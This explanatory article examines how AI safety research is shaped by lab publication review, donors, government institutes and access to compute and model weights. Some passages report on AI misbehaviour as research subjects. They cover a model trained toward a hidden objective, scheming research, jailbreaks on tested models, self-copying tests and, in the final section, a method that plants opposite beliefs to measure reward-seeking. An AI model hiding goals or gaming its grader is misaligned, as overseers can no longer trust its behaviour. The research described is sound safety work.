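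Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit, the option Carlini turned down a few months later. Their work explains much of the difference. Brundage studied how governments should regulate companies like OpenAI, so readers had good reason to doubt him while OpenAI paid his salary. Carlini wanted to make particular models more secure, so it helped to work where people build them.

Other former employees describe OpenAI less favourably. One, speaking anonymously to Transformer, remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former researcher also said that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Daniel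 Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, told Fortune there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI.

A similar dispute arose over economic research. According to Gizmodo, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher now at METR, wrote in a parting message that his team was in effect becoming the company's advocacy arm. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* records that WIRED relied on four anonymous sources, who linked the change to at least two departures, and that OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* adds that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then told staff that the company should "build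 solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects".

Both companies clearly review research for reasons other than its quality, and at least two well-known researchers have said publicly that this was part of why they left. It is much less clear how many important safety findings these reviews have blocked. Most of the evidence comes from former employees, several of them anonymous, and the companies have not published figures on what they reject.

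### What companies have reason to study

Companies influence research long before anyone submits a paper for approval. Oscar Delaney and two colleagues at IAPS sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each topic, they considered whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful.

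| Topic | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful chatbots that cause less offence |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Appeal to technical recruits and readiness for rules on explainable decisions, though customers hardly notice |
| Robustness | 10 | Access to high-stakes uses such as surgery and driving |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and customers, but embarrassment if a model fails |
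| Preventing AI from seeking power | 3 | Little benefit today, and possibly less capable products |

The other eight papers covered four smaller topics. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three areas. The first was safety by design, which includes trying to prove mathematically that a system will behave in certain ways. The second was the risks that arise when AI systems interact, on which they found no papers. The third was "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that they can test remedies on them.

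The forecast has done badly on model organisms. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded. Delaney and colleagues had deliberately left the values of a company's staff out of their analysis, and those values may explain the forecast's failure here. They also suspected that Anthropic's history, rather than any commercial advantage, might explain why it had written most of the interpretability papers.

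IAPS also gives good reasons for companies to keep some safety research private. A paper that explains a defence may show attackers how to defeat it, so companies probably do more work on robustness than they publish. Some techniques make a model both safer and more capable, and publishing them could help competitors or hostile governments. Other results stay inside a company only because nobody wants to write them up.

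The security argument is strong when a paper describes a flaw that nobody has fixed, but it does not justify hiding that a competitor's model did better or that AI may eliminate certain jobs. Even for flaws, a deadline usually works better than indefinite secrecy. Project Zero, a Google team that finds flaws in other companies' software, generally gives those companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. DeepMind's embargo at least has an end date, whereas a review that lets communications staff object to a paper's tone may not.

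### Nonprofits and their friends

Nonprofit researchers can publish as soon as they and their managers are satisfied. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like "three years in the rest of the world", so even a fast conference is too slow. Nonprofits can also concentrate on one problem without teaching students or improving a product. But to keep going, they have to persuade donors that the problem matters.

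Critics say the nonprofits are insular. Federal research agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so most organisations depend on a small circle of donors, many of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These donors also fund many programmes that train new researchers. METR has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. It grew out of Paul Christiano's nonprofit, and Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Many researchers in the San Francisco area also have friends or partners at the companies whose models they study.

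Peer review is often limited as well. In 2023 David Krueger, the Montreal professor, listed reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Many post on LessWrong, an online forum, or on the more selective Alignment Forum, where new members must first earn the trust of existing ones, and a professional job in alignment is not enough to get in. Alex Altair, who recently recruited a small research team, admitted that it was much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet strangers.

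These facts are well documented, but they don't show that a friendship or a grant changed a particular result. People who spoke to Transformer generally thought that researchers handled these conflicts in good faith. University departments also have many couples and old friends, and peer review in machine learning is so overloaded that some reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews. The informal system is also fairly open, since anyone can read most of the work for free, and people discuss it in detail within days.

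Groupthink is a more convincing charge than corruption, because people who share a worry may be too ready to see evidence for it. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming by AI models with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that in both cases a close-knit group read too much into striking anecdotes, but they took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better experiments. Their criticism shows that outsiders do scrutinise this research, but it came only after the claims had attracted wide attention. The most thorough statistical criticism of METR's time horizons also came late, from two Berkeley academics about a year after METR introduced the method.

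Nonprofits that test models for companies may also face limits on what they can publish. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, citing trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts to reports as a way to protect confidential information (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*). METR has won looser terms over the years, but a new group without its reputation has less bargaining power. Delaney and colleagues at IAPS also warned that companies may prefer evaluators whose tests are easier to pass. Their suspicion is reasonable, though they did not identify an evaluator that had weakened a test for this reason.

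### Government institutes and their ministers

A government institute doesn't have to sell a product or please donors, and its staff can work with classified information. But a new minister can quickly change what it works on. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The next month, WIRED reported that the American institute's parent agency had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its research partners, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The American government removed "safety" from the institute's name that June.

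Elected governments are entitled to set priorities for the research they fund, and their institutes can contribute most on national security. But a researcher who had spent two years measuring bias for either institute would have had good reason to look for another job.

Governments also want things from the companies they test. On the day Britain renamed its institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. This gives ministers a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that they have softened a test result. The institute has reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, including Anthropic's.

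When the British institute published results for five language models in May 2024, it identified them only by colours, such as Red and Purple. Readers learned that basic jailbreaks worked on all five, but not which companies had made them. Anonymity may have been a reasonable concession to get companies to cooperate, since the institute was new and had no legal power to demand access. It now names some of the models in its reports. Summerfield's paper also shows that its staff can publicly question the evidence for a danger that the institute takes seriously.

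### Who can afford to be unpopular?

Tenure gives the strongest protection to slow and unfashionable work, such as Stuart Russell's assistance games. But researchers get it only after the years in which unusual work is most likely to hurt their careers. Research on bias also has its best chance at universities, now that company researchers have largely lost interest in it and the British and American institutes have turned to other topics.

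Companies can be patient with research that other people consider pointless if somebody senior believes in it, as Google and OpenAI were with Chris Olah's work on circuits. They are much less dependable when a finding makes a product look bad or a safety measure makes it less useful. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team within a year, even though the team had a senior champion, an ambitious goal and a public promise of computing power.

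Nonprofits are the best setting for studying questions that seem premature. The Alignment Research Center tested whether models could copy themselves when none came close to doing so, and few reviewers or product managers would have paid for that. A nonprofit researcher who concluded that the danger from AI was exaggerated would have a harder time raising money, because most available donors give out of concern about it.

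Government institutes are well suited to running tests that involve state secrets and to building useful tools, such as Inspect, that would earn a professor few citations. They are poorly suited to subjects that the next minister may dislike. A tenured professor is best placed to publish a result that would embarrass a company, disappoint donors and annoy a minister, as long as the professor can obtain it without the company's help.

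## How long does the money last, and who can end it?

A tenured professor's salary lasts until retirement, but the professor's students and computers usually depend on grants that run out after a few years. Researchers in other settings can lose their salary and budget at once.

| Source of money | Usual period | Who can end it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral funding | Up to about six years in the US | The university, or whoever funds the supervisor | Usually at the end of an academic year |
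| Public research grant | Three to five years | Review panels, and sometimes the government | Normally at renewal |
| Company budget | About a year | Executives | Within days |
| Philanthropic grant | One to three years | Grantmakers and the donors behind them | At renewal, or at once if the donor goes bankrupt |
| Government institute | One to five years | Ministers and legislators | A new mandate takes a day, a new budget longer |

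The official funding period is only a rough guide to how long the money lasts. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years and closed it after ten months. Public grants used to be safer, but in spring 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled more than a thousand active grants because they no longer fitted the government's priorities.

### What patient money buys

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave Capecchi the grant and advised him to drop the third, but he put nearly all his effort into it. Four years later the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our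 advice." In 2007 Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He later said that if the results had come too late for the renewal, his NIH funding would have ended.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether scientists take more risks when their funder tolerates failure. It studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit, appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who depended mainly on the NIH. The institute funds people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time, and gives anyone it drops another two years of money. A typical NIH grant pays for a specified project for about three years.

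The institute was lenient at first. It dropped about 15% of its investigators at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. How much investigators had published affected their chances of being kept only at the second review.

The institute chooses scientists who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would flatter it. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's probability p of being chosen, based on earlier publications, funding and other characteristics. They weighted each prizewinner in proportion to

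p ÷ (1 − p)

A prizewinner with a 50% chance of selection got a weight of 1, while one with a 10% chance got 0.11. This weighting made the comparison group resemble the people the institute chose. The economists compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

By this estimate, an appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The investigators also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They changed subjects more, and NIH reviewers gave their later grant applications worse scores than those of the prizewinners. If the institute had merely picked future stars, that would explain the successes more easily than the extra failures.

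The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years, and a gap appeared only after four or five. A funder that checked the results after three years would have seen no benefit from its patience.

The study can't show how much of the effect came from longer funding, because the investigators also had more money, more freedom to change direction and detailed advice from leading scientists. Per dollar, they published no more papers than researchers funded by the NIH. The judges may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. All the scientists were exceptional biologists. Machine learning experiments are usually much faster than experiments on mice, so the benefits of longer funding might appear sooner in AI safety.

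### The billion-dollar donor

Philanthropic grants for AI safety are often shorter than the NIH's. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offers most recipients $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The largest grants are not much longer. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, $68 million over three.

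Redwood's history shows that short grants can still add up to patient funding. Its adversarial training project fell well short of its goal, and it later gave up most of its interpretability research. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, still gave it about $25 million over three years, the last $5.3 million of it in 2023. The 2023 money helped Redwood develop its newer research on using untrustworthy models safely, known as AI control, which is now among its best-known work. An NIH panel that judged Redwood by its first project might well have ended its funding.

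Coefficient Giving has also become a far larger donor than the others. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field. The organisation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Transformer's earlier total of $205 million since January 2024 was much lower, probably because it covered only one of Coefficient Giving's programmes.

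The largest safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the co-inventor of AI safety via debate. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving also gave him an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Odd ideas are therefore easier to fund, because nobody has to persuade a committee, but a project's survival may also depend on two people's opinions.

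Coefficient Giving is deliberately moving quickly because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, in which case a ten-year grant would be a poor way to prepare. It also argues that organisations need time to hire people and make plans, so they can do more with money now than with the same amount in two years.

Other donors are giving more as well. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists 11 funders and what they give, though many of its figures are guesses. On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026. Most of the change comes from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and may direct $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation, which may give $250 million after giving nothing for AI safety in 2025.

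There are fewer independent sources of money than there are funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors to Coefficient Giving. Tallinn and Moskovitz are also helping to start Lightcone Commons, another fund on the list. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, so it would have less to give if investors lost confidence in AI.

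### When FTX collapsed

AI safety research lost a major donor in 2022. That February, the FTX Foundation, funded mostly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched the FTX Future Fund to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund promised at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. It received more than 1,700 applications within three weeks. It also gave over 100 people budgets to distribute, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

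By mid-June the FTX fund had made about $132 million in grants and investments and expected to make another $25 million soon. Only about $20 million of the $132 million was for AI, and the rest was for the fund's other causes, including preventing pandemics and promoting effective altruism. The 2026 genealogy of safety research puts FTX's pledge at launch at about $160 million and its payments at only $18.7 million, which overstates how much FTX failed to deliver. The launch announcement contains no such pledge. The $160 million is probably the total made and expected by mid-June for all causes, while the $18.7 million covers only AI safety grants to named recipients. The genealogy's broader estimate is about $32 million.

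The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their warning that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), some researchers at leading universities never got the money they had been promised, and others were trying to return grants before anyone could order them to.

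Grantees who had already received their money could still lose it. American law lets a bankrupt company's estate recover some of the gifts the company made while it was insolvent, since the money should have gone to its creditors. FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations and started with the largest. They recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to a passage quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*. BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk, returned everything it had received. Effective Ventures, the legal home of several effective altruism projects, returned all of the roughly $22.5 million it received in 2022. Many small grantees also got letters demanding repayment, and most of them remained at risk until the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024 (*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*).

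The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Beth Barnes was then building the team that became METR, had received $1.25 million from FTX. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said it would set aside and return the money, which it believed morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The decision was easy because ARC had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. That same month, Open Philanthropy awarded ARC a two-year grant for the same amount. Four months later, OpenAI published the results of ARC's tests of GPT-4.

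FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Because FTX received shares in return, the bankruptcy estate could sell them to other investors and Anthropic could keep the cash. The collapse cost Anthropic very little, although it forced charities to repay donations they had already spent.

### What governments pay for

Government programmes often have longer budgets than philanthropic ones. Canada announced 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its AI safety institute (about US$7 million a year), and Australia announced 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years (about US$5 million a year). The British institute has had much more, about £50 million a year (roughly US$60 million). The genealogy records a single budget of US$10 million for the American institute.

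The NSF set up a $20 million programme in 2023 for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of it, so even this public programme relied partly on the field's largest private donor. University researchers still benefited, because the NSF has its own reviewers and its grants look good to hiring committees.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is closer to the Howard Hughes model. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, looks for ways to guarantee mathematically that an AI system will stay within agreed risk limits. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for this, and it may well fail. But the law that created ARIA in 2022 explicitly requires it to tolerate failure and prevents ministers from dissolving it during its first ten years, though they can still cut its budget.

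The genealogy found $764 million in grants, $339 million of it from government programmes, and concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That conclusion already looks out of date, because Coefficient Giving committed more in 2025 alone than the genealogy found in all government programmes up to mid-2026. The comparison is rough, since much of the government figure is announced budgets, which may differ from what the institutes spent, and the genealogy missed some programmes.

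Its figures for individual subjects are even less reliable. It lists only $1.04 million for interpretability, barely enough to pay a few senior engineers for a year. That total leaves out the salaries of the teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and general grants to organisations that spent part of the money on interpretability. It does show that hardly any donors labelled their grants as interpretability funding, perhaps because companies were already paying for so much of the research.

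### Two institutes without "safety"

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their AI institutes' names in 2025, but the British institute changed less than its new name suggests. Ministers wanted it to focus on national security threats and crime, and it set up a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI. It also kept working on alignment, and in July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, which offers outside researchers grants of up to £1 million. The project has since grown to about £27 million, with OpenAI among its contributors. Researchers studying how to keep powerful AI under human control could apply for more public money after the renaming than before it.

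The American institute had a harder year. The Biden administration had created it without legislation, and President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025. The institute's first director left in February, when news reports also said that its parent agency planned to dismiss many recent hires. The institute was barely a year old, so nearly all its staff were recent hires. In June it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was told to study demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and protect American companies from burdensome rules abroad. That September it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

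Both institutes have outlasted the governments that founded them, and as of late 2026 the British one still tests frontier models before release. Researchers working on national security have had fairly steady support because both old and new ministers wanted their work.

Losing staff may be a bigger problem for the British institute than losing ministers' support. Irving was its chief scientist before he took charge of Resolution, which has $160 million, about two and a half times the institute's annual budget.

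### Investors want a return

Venture capitalists have also begun to fund safety work. The genealogy lists five investments totaling about $268 million. Goodfire, the interpretability company, raised $50 million, nearly 50 times the total for interpretability grants in the genealogy. Gray Swan raised $40 million. The other three companies, Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera, mainly sell products that protect businesses' AI systems from attack.

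Investors typically give a young company enough money for about two years and expect it to grow quickly in that time. They hope to sell their shares for many times what they paid, and most venture funds have to return money to their own backers after about ten years. Protect AI raised $108.5 million before Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, bought it for $634.5 million. Check Point, a competitor of Palo Alto Networks, bought Lakera in 2025.

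Selling a company can bring its methods to thousands of the buyer's customers, but it is riskier for the company's research. A new owner has good reason to keep a filter that blocks attacks on chatbots, but little reason to keep paying someone to find out why the attacks work. Goodfire hopes to reverse-engineer whole models, which is unusually ambitious for a company with investors and will test how long they are willing to fund the work.

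### One patient funder or several impatient ones?

Suppose one project has a single patient funder that drops 15% of its grantees at each review, about the rate at Howard Hughes's first review. Another has three impatient funders, each paying a third of the budget and with a 30% chance of leaving. If the three decide independently, the chance that they all leave at once is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so the second project is much less likely to close. But the chance that at least one of them leaves is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 66%. The second project will probably have to find new money or lay people off, and its leaders will spend a lot of time writing applications.

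If the three funders share a donor or listen to the same advisers, they may withdraw at the same time. The risk of closure could then approach 30%, twice the risk for the project with one patient funder.

Safety research has mostly fared better with several funders than with one. No single funder could have stopped research on adversarial robustness. ARC could return its FTX money without interrupting its work because it had other supporters. OpenAI was both the employer and the only funder of the Superalignment team, which could do nothing when the company lost interest. Some nonprofits now deliberately spread the risk across several funders. FAR.AI's supporters in 2025, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, committed more than $30 million (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)).

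Patient funders have been more useful to particular groups whose first ideas disappointed, as Redwood's did. The best example is CIFAR's support for neural networks, but this cost CIFAR little because universities were already paying the researchers' salaries. Patient donors also can't help if the employer won't let researchers spend the money, as happened to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

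Small, quick grants can help a group attract a large funder's attention. In August 2023 four people with budgets from Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution. Manifund uses this story to raise money in *Regranting in 2026*, which naturally gives less space to unsuccessful grants. Still, few funders would have offered $160 million to a group with no track record.

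Having several funders has therefore protected lines of research better than having one, though the safety nonprofits have never had to manage without their largest funder. When FTX collapsed, its fund was less than a year old and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could step in. If Coefficient Giving stopped now, the next-largest donor, Longview, could replace only about a third of that money, even if Longview gave up everything else it funds.

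## How much depends on computing power and access to models?

People who say that universities can't keep up with companies often mix up four needs that call for different remedies. For example, a donor can buy safety researchers more computers, but only OpenAI can let them study its unfinished models.

Researchers need computing power to train models when they test adversarial training, compare training methods or give a model a deliberate flaw. They also need it to study a model that somebody else has trained. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so just loading the model takes at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

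Access to models is a separate problem from computing power. Interpretability research and gradient-based attacks require a model's weights and activations, which researchers don't get if they can only send prompts to a company's server. Finding out how training changed a frontier model, or whether the model is safe to release, requires access to unreleased versions.

| Research | Power to train | Power to study | Internals | Unreleased models |
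|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, such as agent foundations | None | None | No | No |
| Attacks on image classifiers | Little | Little | Usually | No |
| Linear probes | Very little | Enough to run the model | Yes | Only to monitor a company's newest models |
| Sparse autoencoders for a large model | A lot | A lot | Yes | No |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Usually none | A lot for long tasks | Helpful | Yes, if the result is to affect a release |
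| How training changes a frontier model | A lot | A lot | Usually | Yes |

### Four chips for a few days

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 university researchers at 35 institutions about their access to GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculations in AI. A typical respondent could use four GPUs at a time for several days. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest data centre chip, and some waited two or three days for their turn on a shared machine.

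About 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. Renting is expensive for anyone who needs a machine for years. A machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

The survey was small, and it may have attracted people with complaints because the team recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth. Access to computing power also varied widely. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four GPUs in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) had already found that after deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities became more prominent at the main AI conferences, while less prestigious universities fell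 behind.

Company teams have more powerful hardware on average, but not all of them do. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with company members used hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Only around 30% of company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped university team.

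The gap is widest for the largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that among notable models that used more computing power than three-quarters of their contemporaries, university teams built about 65% in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. A 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies' models were on average 29 times as large as universities', and that companies produced 96% of the largest ones (Eastwood, in *Industry now dominates AI research*). The paper measured size by number of parameters, which is only a rough guide to computing power.

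Since then companies have built much larger data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the largest had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 690,000 in March 2026. Lee calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could train 23 models on the scale of GPT-4 every month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, 2025). Companies also use these sites to serve customers, so their safety researchers get only part of the capacity.

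### What $1 million can rent

In late November 2026, renting an H100 cost about $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A year has 8,760 hours, so the number of H100s that $1 million can keep running for a year is

$1,000,000 ÷ ($2.95 × 8,760) ≈ 39

The same money would pay for only 12 of Nvidia's newer and faster B200s, at $9.52 an hour. These prices are rough. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. $1 million would cover 42 H100s at the first price or 32 at the second.

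Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Transformer. If they were all H100s at $2.95 an hour each, $1 million would pay for less than three and a half hours, so no ordinary research grant could fund a frontier training run.

But $1 million is enough for large experiments on small models. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four H100s could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in eight days. At the current rental price, $1 million would pay for more than 400 such runs. A group with that budget could study how a certain behaviour develops in small models, but it couldn't test whether the same thing happens in a frontier model.

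### Public computers and borrowed models

The US National Science Foundation began a two-year pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, giving researchers time on government supercomputers and on cloud services donated by companies. The pilot's first call for proposals focused on safe and trustworthy AI, including interpretability and resistance to attacks, and led to 35 projects in May 2024. By summer 2025 the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams, many of them using AI in other sciences.

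Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software to the pilot, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Split equally among 400 teams, this would come to $125,000 each, enough to run about five H100s for a year at the current price. The pilot also provided time on the public supercomputers. But it never came close to the $2.6 billion over six years that a government task force had proposed for the full resource.

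Britain's AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. It has less than 1% of the computing power Epoch AI estimated for the largest data centre in March 2026. Researchers in medicine, climate science and other fields share it, though the government promised the AI Security Institute priority access.

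Public computing resources, like the institutes, depend on government funding decisions. In August 2024 a new British government dropped £500 million that its predecessor had promised for expanding the country's public AI computing resource. Five months later it promised to increase the resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

David Bau's National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) makes large open-weight models cheaper to study by keeping them loaded on shared hardware, so researchers don't each need their own copy. The National Science Foundation gave it $9 million in 2024. A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary laptop, specifying which activations to record or change. NDIF's software, NNsight, sends these instructions to the server, which carries them out as the model runs and returns only the requested results.

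Someone with no GPUs can use NDIF to look inside Llama 3.1 405B, a model too large for a well-equipped university machine with eight GPUs. But retraining the whole model still takes a lot of hardware, and NDIF can host only models whose developers have published the weights.

Companies also give researchers credits for using their closed models. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 per project, and Anthropic has a similar programme for safety research. $1,000 is plenty for a study that asks a model a few thousand short questions, but long tests of AI agents can use it up quickly. Credits don't include access to the model's weights or activations, and a company can retire a model before anyone has repeated the experiment.

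Open-weight models have probably helped university researchers more than any of these programmes. After Google released BERT in 2018, researchers studied it so closely that the work got its own name, BERTology. By 2021 BERT and its close relatives appeared in 65 NeurIPS papers, about 3% of the total, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. University researchers could do this work because Google had already paid to train the model.

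Researchers depend on companies to keep releasing open-weight models. EconoTimes reported that American limits on access to advanced computing may force Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, to wait 12 months or more between releases instead of six. Most companies that publish weights release only the finished model, without the training data or earlier versions. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released its OLMo 3 models in 2025 with their data and snapshots from different stages of training, but the largest has only 32 billion parameters. That year the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to help the institute build larger open models for science.

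### Is the shortage exaggerated?

Much of the work described above needed little computing power. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated their attack on handwritten digits, and Redwood traced its circuit in GPT-2 small. A few Anthropic researchers showed superposition in networks with two neurons. These researchers had time, good ideas and colleagues who took them seriously, and much more computing power would not have replaced any of these.

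Some university researchers could also do more with the computers they already have. The developers of Pythia-1B trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s would take 41 days to train it with standard settings, but 18 with the best combination of existing techniques for saving time and memory. They extrapolated from a few training steps, so a full run might hit delays. Even so, a lack of engineering knowledge can more than double training time.

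These savings are not enough for larger models. The 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia would take about 170 days to train on the same four A100s, and it is tiny by current standards. Time can also limit research as much as money does. Two desktop GPUs costing about $4,000 together could train Pythia-1B in 108 days, while four H100s costing $130,000 would take eight days. A doctoral student might accept 108 days for a single run, but not for each of the ten runs needed to compare five methods twice.

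Such comparisons are useful because companies have less reason to run them once a model works. OpenAI's CLIP, which links images with text, performed very well in 2021, and researchers at first attributed much of its success to one part of its training method. More careful experiments two years later showed that this part mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that researchers might have explored more alternatives in the meantime if smaller groups had been able to run those experiments.

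Joining a company doesn't always give researchers the computing power or model access they need. Some employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics. Even OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly struggled to get computing power. A researcher with four reliable GPUs and a free choice of subject may do better than one whose company has a vast data centre but who can't get time on it.

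This is a good argument against waiting for a supercomputer before starting, and it applies best to inventing methods and explaining general mechanisms. It is weaker for finding out whether a frontier model has a particular problem, because work on GPT-2 cannot show whether a much more capable model recognises when it is being tested or hides its reasoning.

### Snapshots of o3

Companies train their strongest models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, often a computer program, scores the results. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which Apollo Research and OpenAI call reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want.

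Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer double ones. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If R₁ is the share of the first copy's programs that use mainly single quotation marks, and R₂ is the share for the second copy, the measure is

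gap = ln(R₁ ÷ (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ ÷ (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The formula uses the logarithm of the odds because a habit that is already very common or very rare can't change by many percentage points.

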